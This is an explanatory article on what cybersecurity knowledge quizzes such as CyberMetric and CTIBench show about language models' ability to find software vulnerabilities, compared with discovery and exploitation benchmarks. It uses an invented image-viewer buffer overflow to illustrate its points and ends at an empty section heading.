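# Security knowledge quizzes and real bug finding as evidence about cybersecurity language models

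## Vulnerabilities, security-trained models and two kinds of test

A security-trained language model is a general language model trained further on security text or tasks. Cisco, Google and several smaller groups have each built one. Developers usually report such models' scores on quizzes, which are tests that ask about supplied text or remembered facts and give the model no code to search. Two common quizzes are CyberMetric, a set of multiple-choice questions on security knowledge, and CTIBench, a set of tasks in threat intelligence (collected information about attackers, their methods and known vulnerabilities).

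A vulnerability, or bug for short, is a flaw in software that someone can use to break its security. For someone who wants a model to find bugs, the closest test is a discovery test, in which the model must locate a vulnerability in code with no hint of what it is or where it lies. What one can infer about bug finding from each kind of score depends on how much of the work is already done when the test begins, as the example of a single small bug shows.

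### One bug, from code to record

Suppose that an image viewer, Lantern, displays the caption inside a picture file. (Lantern and its bug are invented.) The first byte of the caption data gives the caption's length, and the text follows. The programmer wrote this in the language C:

```c
void show_caption(const unsigned char *data) {
    char caption[64];
    int length = data[0];
    memcpy(caption, data + 1, length);
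    draw_text(caption, length);
}
```

The second line reserves 64 bytes of memory. But one byte can hold any number up to 255, so a file can specify a caption length of 200 bytes. The `memcpy` line then copies all 200, and the last 136 overwrite whatever the program stored next to the reserved space. Ordinary pictures have short captions that don't trigger the bug, so it can go unnoticed for years.

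Discovery happens when someone notices that no line compares `length` with 64. If Lantern's maintainers don't yet know of the bug, it is a zero-day. The finder only suspects a vulnerability at this point, because code elsewhere might reject long captions before they reach this function. To confirm it, the finder makes a proof of concept, an input or program that shows the vulnerability is real. A picture with a 200-byte caption is enough if Lantern crashes on opening it. A small overflow may do no visible damage, so testers often build the program with a sanitizer. *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* explains that a sanitizer checks every memory access and crashes the program when one is invalid.

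The finder then writes to the maintainers. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) list the usual steps but do not require them. These include keeping the bug secret while the supplier prepares a fix and agreeing on a publication date. Lantern's maintainers reproduce the crash and confirm the bug. Under the rules, the organisations that assign identifiers should accept a supplier's finding that a vulnerability exists. They should not treat behaviour with no security impact as a vulnerability, so somebody also has to judge what an attacker would gain. The fix is one line that refuses any caption longer than 64 bytes.

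The next step is a CVE record, the public entry for one known vulnerability, with an identifier and a short description. The CVE Program reserves identifiers beginning CVE-1900 for examples, so this bug can be CVE-1900-0001. The record must name an affected product, describe the vulnerability in prose and link to at least one public reference. Lantern's record might read, "Versions before 2.4 copy an image caption without checking its length, which allows a crafted file to crash the viewer or run code." Once that is public, the bug is an n-day, a publicly known vulnerability, even if it has no fix. The CVE rules call for an identifier whether or not a fix exists, so the number of CVE records is not the number of repaired bugs.

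The record should also give the type of weakness from CWE, a public catalogue of weaknesses. MITRE's *CWE-120*, the entry for copying input to a buffer without checking its size, describes Lantern's mistake almost word for word. MITRE's *CWE-787*, the entry for writing outside a buffer, also fits. Its narrower types include CWE-120 and an entry for overflows on the stack, the region of memory where C normally puts a variable like `caption`. One bug can therefore have several defensible labels, and a CVE record may include more than one.

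Last, an analyst scores the bug with CVSS, a standard formula that turns a vulnerability's properties into a severity score from 0 to 10. The analyst writes those properties as a short string of abbreviations. Under version 3.1 of the formula, Lantern's could begin with AV:L/AC:L/PR:N/UI:R, which means that the attack works locally, without special conditions or privileges, once a user opens the file. The next entry, S:U, means that the damage stays within the part of the system that the viewer controls. The string could then end with C:H/I:H/A:H, for a high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability. Together, these entries give a score of 7.8, which counts as high. An analyst who thought that the bug could only crash the viewer would set the first two impacts to none and get 5.5, which is medium. The score therefore depends on the analyst's judgement, even though the formula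 is exact. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, a guide from the US government's vulnerability database, warns that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". It also describes a policy of assuming the worst where a supplier withholds details, so a record with no details gets a 10.

Another catalogue, MITRE ATT&CK, often appears in the same quizzes. It lists the techniques attackers use, each with an identifier, and has no entries for individual flaws such as Lantern's bug. Technique T1003.007, for instance, is gathering passwords from the part of a Linux system that exposes the memory of running programs.

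### What finding the bug takes

A quiz question about Lantern would start at the end of this path, after somebody has already picked out the function, worked out what is wrong with it and proved it. The question might supply the published description and ask for the CWE type or the CVSS string. Or it might leave Lantern out and ask for a textbook fact, such as which programming error causes a buffer overflow.

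A discovery test starts from the code, and the six lines above would be a very small part of it. The codebases in CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 past vulnerabilities in open-source projects, average 1,117 files and roughly 390,000 lines, according to *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*. Nobody can give every line the same attention, so the first task is to choose where to look, for example by checking code that reads files from strangers before code that draws menus.

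CVE-Bench provides some evidence on how much this choice matters. It tests whether agents (models that work in a loop, running commands and reading the results) can attack 40 web applications with known critical vulnerabilities. Without a description of the vulnerability, too little exploration accounted for 67.5% to 80% of the failures. With a description, the share fell to between 37.5% and 55%, so the description clearly replaced part of the search. The agents used GPT-4o, which is old by now, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

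After choosing the caption code, the finder must trace data through it. The caption's length comes from the file, which an attacker controls. In a real program, that length may pass through several functions before it reaches the copy. The finder then hypothesizes that a caption over 64 bytes will overrun the buffer, and tests this with a file that contains one.

The finder must also reject false leads. Lantern may contain a second `memcpy`, for the photographer's name, that looks just like the first but is protected by a check in another file. A model that flagged every copy in the program would report every real bug of this kind, which is a perfect detection rate, but it would also give the maintainers many false positives, reported vulnerabilities that are not vulnerabilities. Even strong models produce some. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reported one real low-severity vulnerability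 and four false positives in curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

Quiz knowledge is useful for finding bugs. A model that doesn't understand buffer overflows is unlikely to suspect one, and knowing the CWE types gives it hypotheses to test. But this helps with only one of the five steps, and Lantern's bug requires only the most basic knowledge of this kind. The hard part would be finding the right function and checking whether anything upstream already protects it.

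### Discovery, reproduction and exploitation

A test can involve real code and still not measure discovery. Much depends on what the model receives at the start:

| Test | What the model receives | What it must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz | Lantern's CVE record, or a general question | A CWE type, a CVSS string or the letter of an answer |
| Discovery | Lantern's source code | The location of the bug and an account of it |
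| Reproduction | The code and a description of the bug | A picture that triggers the bug |
| Exploitation | The code, a description and often the crashing picture | Control over the computer that opens the picture |

CyberGym can serve as more than one of these because it has four levels of information. The model gets only the code at the lowest level. The second level adds a description, the third adds a trace of the crash, and the highest adds the fix and the repaired code. The benchmark mainly uses the second level, so its headline scores measure reproduction. ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 real vulnerabilities, tests a later stage, exploitation, and also gives the model a crashing input.

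Epoch AI collected about fifteen security benchmarks in June 2026 and found that they mostly measure how well models build exploits. It found no benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code that was still hard enough to distinguish the leading models. A high score on "cyber benchmarks" may therefore be weak evidence that a model can find vulnerabilities.

The abilities to find bugs and to exploit them overlap. Epoch AI attributes Mythos Preview's low number of false positives partly to its skill at exploits, since a working exploit confirms that the bug is real. A failed exploit is weaker evidence about a model's ability to find bugs, because the model may have found and triggered the bug but failed to take control of the machine. A test that scores only the last step gives that model the same zero as a model that found nothing.

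Benchmark designers often call a test "zero-day" if the model gets no description of the vulnerability, and "one-day" if it gets one. All 40 vulnerabilities in CVE-Bench's zero-day setting come from the government's public database, so they are n-days with the description withheld. A model's training data may have included them, in which case the model can name the bug by memorization, recalling it from training instead of searching for it.

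Researchers call this problem contamination, meaning that test questions, answers or the underlying vulnerabilities appear in a model's training data. One defence is to use only bugs that became public after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. New bugs are plentiful. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that CVE disclosures for 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November.

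Any test in which a model works on code also needs a harness, meaning the tools, prompts, budget and control program the model uses to do the task. The harness can greatly affect the score. In MHBench, a test of attacks on simulated networks, Claude Sonnet 4 reached critical assets in 3 of 40 networks with one harness and in 37 of 40 with another. MHBench tests network intrusion rather than bug finding, but bug-finding scores also depend on both the model and the harness.

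### Why developers report quizzes

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next word in a very large body of general text. Continued pretraining extends this training with text from one field. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and may respond to a question with more questions. Instruction tuning then trains the model on examples of requests with suitable responses, so that it does what a user asks. Tool use and long tasks generally depend on instruction tuning.

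*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2025) describes Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B, a base model made by continuing the pretraining of Meta's Llama 3.1-8B on security text. Because base models often fail to follow instructions reliably, the researchers chose multiple-choice questions and the matching of vulnerability descriptions to CWE types, and used only two of CTIBench's five parts. The evaluator puts five solved questions before each new one to show what sort of answer should come next, and a program compares the output with the key. It would make little sense to give such a model a codebase and a debugger and tell it to find bugs.

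Quizzes are also cheap to run. Once the questions exist, testing a model on five hundred of them takes only short prompts and an automatic check of its answer letters against the correct ones. By contrast, the CyberGym team spent more than $40,000 on model access and used 1,000 hours of high-end graphics processor time to evaluate 11 models. For CVE-Bench, people needed 5 to 24 hours to reproduce and package each vulnerability.

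The choice of training text makes these scores harder to interpret. Kassianik and colleagues found that common quality filters removed pages from the CVE and ATT&CK databases, and they dropped most of those filters, partly to keep such pages. That is a sensible way to teach a model the field, but CTIBench's questions draw on the same databases, so a gain after this training may come largely from greater familiarity with them. The team also did not present the model as a bug finder. Their report describes it as "not designed or optimized for coding tasks" and leaves security-related coding and tool use to future work.

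## What CyberMetric and similar quizzes ask, and how to read a score

CyberMetric draws on a wider body of text than the CVE and ATT&CK databases. Tihanyi, Ferrag and colleagues (2024) designed it to test knowledge of security as a whole, from cryptography to disaster recovery, with questions that both people and language models could answer. Anyone can give all four versions of the quiz to a model with a few commands, using the *CyberMetric* test in Inspect Evals, a UK government library of tests.

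### How the team built it

The team collected more than 100,000 pages of standards, books, research papers and RFCs, the documents that define the internet's protocols. They cut the text into chunks of 8,000 tokens (roughly 6,000 words). GPT-3.5 then wrote ten multiple-choice questions from each chunk, with four options per question. The fixed quota kept short documents from filling the test with near-duplicates.

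This produced 11,000 questions. Falcon-180B, another language model, removed 1.7% for errors of grammar or meaning, and people spent 30 hours removing another 2.3%. Later passes corrected the English and cut questions that made no sense without the source, such as those beginning "According to Figure 1". GPT-4, GPT-4o and Mixtral-8x7B then checked the answers to the remaining 10,470, and human experts reviewed every question that at least one of these models flagged.

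The review took more than 200 hours and turned up many bad questions. Some had more than one correct answer. Others were out of date. For example, Apache was the most common web server in 2015, but by 2024 it was Nginx. Some referred to a table or chapter the reader couldn't see, and some repeated mistakes from well-regarded source documents. After fixing or removing these, the team had exactly 10,000 questions, from which it also made sets of 80, 500 and 2,000. Experts with at least ten years' experience verified every answer in the sets of 80 and 500. The team estimates that 2–3% of the questions in the largest set are still faulty.

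In the largest set, the experts concentrated on questions that a model had flagged, so an error by GPT-3.5 could survive if all three checkers shared it. This focus may also have slightly raised the checkers' own scores, because the team was most likely to correct or drop questions that the checkers got "wrong". GPT-4o and Mixtral later took the top two places on the 2,000-question set.

### What the questions ask

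RFCs and guidelines from NIST, the US standards agency, account for 2,000 of the 10,000 questions. Four topics have 1,500 each: cryptography; information security and its governance; compliance and disaster recovery; and cloud security with identity management. Network security and penetration testing have 1,000 each. Penetration testing, attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, is the closest topic to bug finding, and no topic covers source code review.

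Tihanyi and colleagues discuss several questions that models found hard. One asks how often people should change their passwords. Older guidelines often recommended every 30 days, but NIST now advises a change only when there is evidence of compromise. A model trained mostly on older documents is likely to get this wrong. Another question asks for the short notation for the subnet mask 255.255.248.0, which marks the part of an internet address that identifies the network. In binary the mask begins with 21 ones, so the answer is /21. A third asks for the XOR of 110101 and 101010. XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ, so the answer is 011111.

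These three questions test a fact that changed, a conversion and a short calculation, and none of them includes a program to search for bugs. A model could answer all three correctly and still be unable to notice that Lantern, the image viewer with the caption bug, never compares `length` with 64.

The rest of the quiz is similar. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) had four language models sort a sample of 2,155 questions from eight security quizzes by whether they need a remembered fact or analysis. By majority vote, they classed more than 95% of CyberMetric's questions as needing only a remembered fact. The four models usually agreed, but they were also among the models the team was testing, so this figure is an estimate.

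### People and models in 2024

GPT-4o had the best score on the full set in 2024, with 88.9%. On the 80-question version it got 77 right, or 96%. That version takes an expert 40 to 60 minutes, and 30 volunteers took it without help. Tihanyi and colleagues report a mean of 72% for the 19 people with security experience, although the individual scores they list average 75%. Nine beginners averaged 47%. The best volunteer, who had a doctorate and three professional certificates, got 71 right.

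Two other volunteers had no experience but scored 87.5% and 83.75%. The researchers became suspicious and found that 92% of the pair's wrong answers matched GPT-3.5's. Both admitted to using the model, and the team disqualified them.

Among the honest volunteers, those with more experience scored higher, presumably because people who work in security learn facts and skills at the same time. The two who used GPT-3.5 scored as well as experts without having their experience. A language model may also have learned the facts from text without the skills a person would have learned with them, so we can't use the human averages to predict how well a model with the same score would do an expert's job.

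Tihanyi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o beat every human expert at closed-book security questions, but they warn against drawing general conclusions about intelligence, intuition or problem-solving. They write that CyberMetric "exclusively focuses on cybersecurity questions and answering knowledge."

Some of the questions may also be flawed. At most a quarter of the volunteers chose the official answer to a question about the purpose of implementing monitoring systems, which is no better than guessing. Since most of the volunteers had security experience, this is probably because several options sounded right and the official answer followed the wording of one source document. The question was in the set of 80 that the experts had fully checked.

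### When the answer format decides the score

In 2024, Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, scored 5.0% on 500 questions and 4.8% on 10,000. Lack of knowledge can't explain scores this low, because random guessing among four options averages 25% and would score between about 21% and 29% on 500 questions 95% of the time. Phi-2, an older and smaller Microsoft model, scored 48% on the same 500. The most likely explanation is that Phi-3-mini rarely gave its answers in the form the scoring program expected.

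Berriche and colleagues found other models doing this. CyberMetric's prompt ends with an instruction to reply in the form "ANSWER: X", where X stands for a letter from A to D. Google's Gemma-4 repeatedly copied the literal X and scored 4.0% on the 500-question set. After the researchers removed the placeholder and reran the test, it scored 95.2%. Foundation-Sec, Cisco's security-trained model, returned nothing for 490 of the 500 questions and scored 1.0%. A more lenient scoring program would not have helped either model, because the missing answers were not in the output.

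Answers that the scoring program can't read can also produce apparent gains. Meta's Llama-3-8B scored 36% on 500 questions as a base model and 76% after instruction tuning. Most of this 40-point gain probably came from answering in the right form rather than from knowing more about security. Anyone reading a very low score or a very large improvement should check what share of the answers were unreadable.

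### Guessing, sampling and repeated runs

Even when the format causes no trouble, a score overstates what a model knows, because some of its guesses are right. Suppose that a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly among four options on the rest. Its score is then *p* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, which rearranges to:

*k* = (*p* − 0.25) / 0.75

Correcting for guessing reduces low scores much more than high ones. GPT-4o's score drops from 88.9% to 85%, the experienced volunteers' from 72% to 63%, and the beginners' from 47% to 29%. Phi-3-mini's drops from 5% to −27%, which is another sign of format trouble, since the share of answers a model knows can't be negative.

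The corrected figure still overstates the knowledge of anyone who guesses well. Someone who could always rule out two of the four options, but had to guess between the other two, would score about 50%. Under the formula, that score would mean they knew a third of the answers, even though they weren't sure of any.

A score also depends on which questions happen to be in the test. If they are a random sample from a large pool of similar questions, the 95% margin of error is about:

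1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

A score of 85% on 500 questions has a 95% margin of error of about 3 points either way. A score of 90% on 80 questions has a margin of about 7 points, so CyberMetric's 80-question set is a poor way to compare models. In 2024, GPT-3.5, Falcon-180B and Google's Gemini-pro 1.0 all scored exactly 90% on that set. On the 10,000-question set, where the margin is less than one point, Gemini scored 87.5%, Falcon 87.0% and GPT-3.5 80.3%. GPT-3.5 had generated those questions, but it was given the source text to do so.

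When two models answer the same questions, it is better to count the questions that only one of them gets right. If one model scores 85% on 500 questions and another scores 88%, they differ by 15 questions. If only the stronger model is right on 35 questions and only the weaker one on 20, two equally good models would produce a split that uneven about one time in twenty. If the counts are 55 and 40, the difference is still 15, but equally good models would produce a split that uneven about one time in seven. Developers rarely publish these counts, but anyone with both sets of answers can work them out.

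Running the same test twice can also give different results. Tihanyi and colleagues let models choose words with some randomness and found that one model's score can vary by as much as 3 to 4 points between runs. Making a model always choose the most probable next token removes most of this variation. Berriche and colleagues ran CyberMetric both ways. The two scores differed by 0.2 to 3 points for the six models that had no trouble with the format, and by 40 points for Primus-Merged, a security-trained model that did.

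Faulty questions limit how high a score can meaningfully go. If 2–3% of the largest set is faulty, a perfectly informed test-taker could be marked wrong on most of those 200 to 300 questions. A model that scored 99% would probably be repeating some of the errors in the answer key. The set of 500 looks cleaner, since Berriche and colleagues found no question in it where at least half of the models with readable answers chose the same "wrong" option.

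### Current scores and saturation

When Berriche and colleagues tested newer models on the 500-question set in the spring of 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 96.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.8%. GPT-4o had scored 93.4% two years earlier. Sonnet answered only 17 more questions correctly than GPT-4o, but it missed only 16. The two newer models are four questions apart, which is well within the margin of error.

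CyberMetric is therefore saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for their scores to distinguish them. In *CyberCertBench*, Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer (2026) reached the same conclusion about the 80-question set. They ranked its questions by how many models got them right, and found that even small models correctly answered nearly all the easy and medium ones. They also had GPT-5 describe what made questions easy, medium or hard, then used those descriptions to sort new questions by difficulty. On CyberMetric, this did worse than sorting at random, which they attributed to a shortage of hard questions.

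Models still lack a lot of security knowledge. Keppler and colleagues also tested them on practice questions for professional certificates, which typically require 80% to pass. The best model scored 62.4% on questions about configuring products from Fortinet, which makes network security equipment. Only one model passed on questions about a formal standard for securing industrial systems, with 81%. The researchers think that training text contains plenty of general security knowledge but few product manuals and formal standards.

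Small models now do well on CyberMetric too. *RedSage* (2026), a paper by the developers of a security-trained model, reports a score of 88.6% for Qwen3-8B, a general model small enough to run on a consumer graphics card. GPT-5 scored 95.6%. A high score no longer helps much in choosing a bug finder, because almost every serious candidate has one, but a low score may still be a warning once formatting problems have been ruled out.

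### SecEval, SecBench, SECURE and MMLU Computer Security

Developers often report scores on four other quizzes alongside CyberMetric. The quizzes differ mostly in who wrote the questions and what sources they used. The GPT-5 scores in this table all come from *RedSage*, so the same team ran every test.

| Quiz | Who wrote the questions, and from what | Size | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberMetric | GPT-3.5, from standards, books and papers | 80 to 10,000 | 95.6% on the set of 500 |
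| SecEval | GPT-4, from textbooks, software documentation, CWE and ATT&CK | 2,189 | 83.0% |
| SecBench | People, from exams, books and a public contest | 47,910 | 87.5% on English multiple-choice |
| SECURE | Mostly GPT-4o, from ATT&CK, CWE, CVE records and government advisories | 4,068 | 88.7% to 92.7% on three of six parts |
| MMLU Computer Security | People, from material available online | 100 | 86.0% |

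SecEval comes closest to covering Lantern's kind of bug. One question is which defence prevents a stack overflow, with options such as a stack canary, a value that a program checks to see whether an overflow has damaged its memory. But only 48 of SecEval's questions are about memory safety.

SecEval's scores are also hard to read. On 927 of its questions, more than one option is correct, and a model gets credit only for picking exactly the right set. Four options allow 15 possible sets, so blind guessing would succeed about 7% of the time on these questions, and the correction for a 25% guessing rate doesn't apply. Berriche and colleagues found that models often gave a single letter when the answer key had several. When they tested GPT-5.4, the service running it rejected SecEval's five-token limit on answers because it required a limit of at least 16. The scoring program counted stray letters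 in the error messages as answers, which gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

People wrote SecBench's questions. Jing, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *SecBench*, took 10,551 multiple-choice questions from exams, books and similar material, and collected the rest through a public contest in which experts graded the entries. Kassianik and colleagues consider it harder than CyberMetric for this reason, and GPT-5's scores fit that view. The team had GPT-4 label each question, and it classed 90.8% of the multiple-choice ones as tests of retained knowledge. Even those it classed as reasoning can be about terminology. In one example, an organisation shuts down a file-transfer service with serious vulnerabilities, and the model must say whether this counts as reducing, avoiding, transferring or accepting the risk. (The answer is avoiding.)

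Outsiders can check only a small part of SecBench, because the team released just 3,000 of its 47,910 questions. Only 661 of those released are multiple-choice questions in English. Most of the researchers work at Tencent, whose own model, Hunyuan-Turbo, came first in the original results with 94.3%. That is a reason to want independent tests on the unreleased questions, though it doesn't make the result wrong.

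*SECURE* (Bhusal, Alam and colleagues, 2024) focuses on industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment such as power grids and factories. GPT-4o wrote 2,036 multiple-choice questions from ATT&CK and CWE pages, and students with security training checked them. Some questions give away the answer. One question is which technique an administrator counters by restricting permissions on the registry, where Windows keeps its settings. The correct option is "Unauthorized Registry Modifications", which a reader who has never heard of a registry could pick by matching the word.

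Other parts of SECURE give the model text to work from. In one, the model reads a CVE record and judges whether a statement about it is true. Blind guessing gets half of these right, so the correction becomes (*p* − 0.5)/0.5, and GPT-4's 87.6% in 2024 falls to 75%. All seven models tested misjudged the same statement, which attributed a bug to the values in a piece of data when the record attributed it to the keys. Another part gives the same statements without the record, and the right response is to say "I don't know". GPT-4 did so 88% of the time and GPT-3.5 only 8%. SECURE also includes 100 CVSS strings to turn into scores, and one of the published examples is the same string that describes Lantern's bug. As Bhusal and colleagues point out, a simple program can do this calculation.

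MMLU Computer Security is the oldest and smallest of the five, a 100-question part of a general test that covers dozens of school and university subjects. Because it has so few questions, its scores in the tests by Berriche and colleagues have a margin of error of up to 7.5 points either way. When they tested ten models with both the original procedure and a standard one, models that ranked higher under one tended to rank lower under the other (a correlation of −0.47). Keppler and colleagues describe the leading models as close to perfect on this test, but GPT-5 scored only 86% in *RedSage*. Keppler and colleagues showed the model five solved examples before each question, while the *RedSage* developers showed GPT-5 none.

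A developer who reports high scores on five of these quizzes has supplied something much closer to one piece of evidence than to five. Berriche and colleagues compared ten models' scores on 23 tasks from eight quizzes, including CTIBench, and found that a single dimension accounted for 95% of the variation. A model that did well on one task usually did well on the others. Some of this is expected because the models varied widely in size, and the largest would probably lead on almost any test.

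## What CTIBench asks, task by task

*CTIBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2024) argues that earlier security quizzes mostly tested memory and missed the practical side of threat intelligence. One of its five tasks tests recall of facts, as nearly all of CyberMetric's questions do. The other four give the model a text to read and classify.

| Task | What goes in | What must come out | Score | Size |
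|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | A question with four options | A letter | Share correct | 2,500 |
| Root cause | A CVE description | A CWE identifier | Share correct | 1,000 |
| Severity | A CVE description | A CVSS string | Average error in points | 1,000 |
| Techniques | A description of malware | A list of ATT&CK identifiers | F1 (explained below) | 60 |
| Threat actor | A report on an attack, without the attacker's name | The attacker's name | Share correct, and share correct or plausible | 50 |

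### Multiple choice

GPT-4o wrote the questions from web pages, and people checked about 3,000 of them against those pages. They corrected wrong answers and dropped questions that had more than one right option. About two thirds of the final 2,500 come from ATT&CK and just under a third from CWE, with a few from standards, regulations and public quizzes. (These shares are approximate, because the counts in the paper add up to only 2,400.)

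Some of the questions are very narrow. One asks which of four malicious programs waits for a "magic packet", a network message with a special pattern, before it acts. The answer is Penquin. This is one of 293 questions that all five models tested in 2024 got wrong. Another asks for a tool that can use PowerShell, a Windows scripting language, to find email accounts. The official answer is Magic Hound, which is a hacking group, not a tool, so some of these failures are probably due to flawed questions.

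Alam and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the models to reason before answering. GPT-4 went from 71.0% to 71.8% while writing six times as much text. GPT-3.5 gained 5 points, Llama 3 8B lost 5.5, and the other two models barely changed. The researchers explain this by arguing that the task relies mainly on memory. A model that has never learned which program waits for a magic packet can't work it out by thinking longer. The results fit this explanation, but GPT-4's comparison is weaker than the others because it already wrote about 30 words per answer without the prompt.

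### From a CVE description to a CWE type

The root cause task uses 1,000 vulnerabilities from 2024, sampled from NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. The model reads each description and chooses from more than 900 CWE entries. Its answer is correct if it matches NVD's label.

The paper illustrates the task with CVE-2018-15506, a bug in the media-streaming program BubbleUPnP. A file in XML, a common format for structured text, can contain an "external entity", which is an instruction to fetch material from somewhere else, such as a file on the same computer. BubbleUPnP carried out these instructions even when they came from strangers. The CVE description identifies the program as "vulnerable to an XML External Entity Processing (XXE) attack" and lists what an attacker could do, such as read files.

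Under MITRE's guidance, an analyst labeling this bug should ignore the list of consequences, which rarely help to identify the weakness, and search CWE for the name of the attack. The search returns CWE-611, "Improper Restriction of XML External Entity Reference". That entry gives XXE as an alternate term, so CWE-611 is the answer.

Matching one phrase is enough to solve the example that Alam and colleagues give, so it doesn't support their claim that this is a very nuanced task that needs a deep understanding of both the description and the catalogue. Other descriptions are less explicit. In the record for Lantern, the invented image viewer, the program copies a caption "without checking its length", and there is no mention of a buffer. Labelling it requires knowing that this is how buffer overflows happen, which takes some understanding.

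Lantern would also show a flaw in the scoring. Both CWE-120 and CWE-787 describe its bug, but a model would get no credit for choosing the one that NVD had not assigned. In 2024, most models did best on descriptions of 54 to 69 words and less well on the longest ones, probably because a long description can also match several weaknesses.

### From a CVE description to a severity score

The severity task uses the same kind of description, from which the model must set the eight properties in a CVSS string. A program then calculates the severity score, so the model's arithmetic doesn't matter. The result is the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance between these scores and the official ones.

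A single property can make a large difference. Take the most severe string possible for a bug with "unchanged scope", meaning that the damage stays within the part of the system that the vulnerable program controls. Its score is the sum of an impact part and an exploitability part, rounded up to one decimal place. With high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability, the impact part is 5.87. The exploitability part is:

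8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

The four weights stand for an attack over a network, low complexity, no privileges and no action by a user. The total is 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8. If the attacker needs an ordinary user account, privileges change from "none" to "low" and their weight falls from 0.85 to 0.62. This lowers the exploitability part to 2.84 and the total to 8.71, which rounds up to 8.8. The bug then moves from critical to high.

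GPT-4's mean error in 2024 was 1.31 points, a little worse than making this one mistake on every vulnerability in the test. The average doesn't show how the errors were spread. A model that was exactly right half the time and off by 2.6 points the other half would have almost the same mean error.

The models were fairly good at judging whether an attack works over a network, how complex it is and whether a user must do something. They were worse at judging privileges, scope, confidentiality and integrity. Alam and colleagues attribute this to missing details in the descriptions. All five models overestimated severity more often than they underestimated it.

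Some mistakes don't change the score, because the formula treats the three kinds of impact alike. A model that answers that an attacker can read all the data but change none of it gets the same score as one that answers that the attacker can change all of it but read none.

The official scores are also open to dispute. Berriche and colleagues cite CVE-2021-42141, whose description mentions only denial of service, in which an attacker makes the system unavailable. NVD assumed high impact on all three properties and scored it 9.8. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, counted only the loss of availability and scored it 7.5. Most models also gave 7.5, but the answer key uses NVD's score, so each was marked as 2.3 points off for what is probably the better answer.

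### From a malware description to attack techniques

ATT&CK has pages on individual malicious programs and the techniques they use. CTIBench takes 60 descriptions from these pages, half of them for malware reported in 2024. The model must list every technique in each description. The prompt includes all the techniques and their identifiers, so the model doesn't have to remember the identifiers.

One description covers Janicab, a malicious program for Macs. It recorded audio, took screenshots, used a scheduled command to keep itself running and carried a valid Apple developer signature. The answers are T1123 (Audio Capture), T1113 (Screen Capture), T1053 (Scheduled Task) and T1553 (Subvert Trust Controls). The first two are easy to match by their names. The last requires recognizing that a valid signature helps malware get past Apple's checks.

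The score is F1, which penalizes both wrong and missing techniques:

F1 = 2 × right / (2 × right + wrong + missed)

If a model finds three of Janicab's four techniques and adds one that doesn't belong, its F1 is 6/8, or 0.75.

The paper is inconsistent about how it combined the results from many descriptions. Its text gives micro-F1, which adds up all the right, wrong and missed techniques before applying the formula, but its results table gives macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the separate descriptions. The two can differ a lot. Suppose a model finds all ten techniques in one description, but in another it misses both techniques and lists two wrong ones. Its micro-F1 is 20/24, or 0.83, and its macro-F1 is the average of 1 and 0, or 0.50.

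### From a report to a threat actor

The last task uses 50 reports in which security companies attribute an attack to a known group. The team replaced the names of the group and its campaigns with a placeholder, and the model must work out which group was responsible.

Groups often have several names, so the scoring program follows links between aliases. When the official answer was CHRYSENE, an Iranian espionage group, GPT-4 answered OilRig, which counted as correct because it is another name for the same group. For a report on MuddyWater, GPT-4 answered APT35, another Iranian group with similar targets, which counted as plausible but not correct. For a report on the Chinese group APT41, it answered APT29, partly because both groups had been active since 2012, and got no credit.

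Of the five tasks, this one is the most like detective work, because the model has to find the explanation that best fits incomplete evidence. It includes only 50 reports, so a score of 52% has a margin of error of about 14 points.

### Results in 2024 and 2026

The first five rows below are the original results. The last two come from tests that Berriche and colleagues ran in spring 2026, using the benchmark's prompts and scoring where possible.

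| Model | Multiple choice | Root cause | Severity (mean error) | Techniques (F1) | Actor: correct | Actor: correct or plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 71.0% | 72.0% | 1.31 | 0.64 | 52% | 86% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.1% | 67.2% | 1.57 | 0.31 | 44% | 62% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 65.4% | 66.6% | 1.09 | 0.46 | 38% | 74% |
| Llama 3 70B | 65.7% | 65.9% | 1.83 | 0.47 | 52% | 80% |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.3% | 44.7% | 1.91 | 0.16 | 28% | 36% |
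| GPT-5.4 | 78.3% | 74.0% | 0.98 | – | 74% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.6% | 75.5% | 0.80 | – | 86% | 94% |

The newer models have no F1 for techniques because Berriche and colleagues marked the answer for each description as right or wrong. The answer key has nearly seven techniques per description, and GPT-5.4 got 3 of the 60 descriptions right and Sonnet got 5. These figures don't show whether models have improved since 2024.

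Attribution improved the most. Some of that improvement may come from memorization, since the original reports could have been in newer models' training data. Alam and colleagues suspected this in 2024.

On the root cause task, Sonnet scores only 3.5 points higher than GPT-4 did two years earlier, although it is a much stronger model. RedSage, a small model trained on security, does about as well. The most likely reason for the small gain is that many of the questions models still get wrong have descriptions that fit more than one CWE type, so even a highly skilled model couldn't tell which one NVD chose.

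A very high score on this task is a warning sign, because the scoring program ignores answers it can't read. Google's Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to the 1,000 questions, and both were correct, so its official score was 100%. After Berriche and colleagues fixed the prompt and the scoring, the model scored 70.9%.

### What AthenaBench changes

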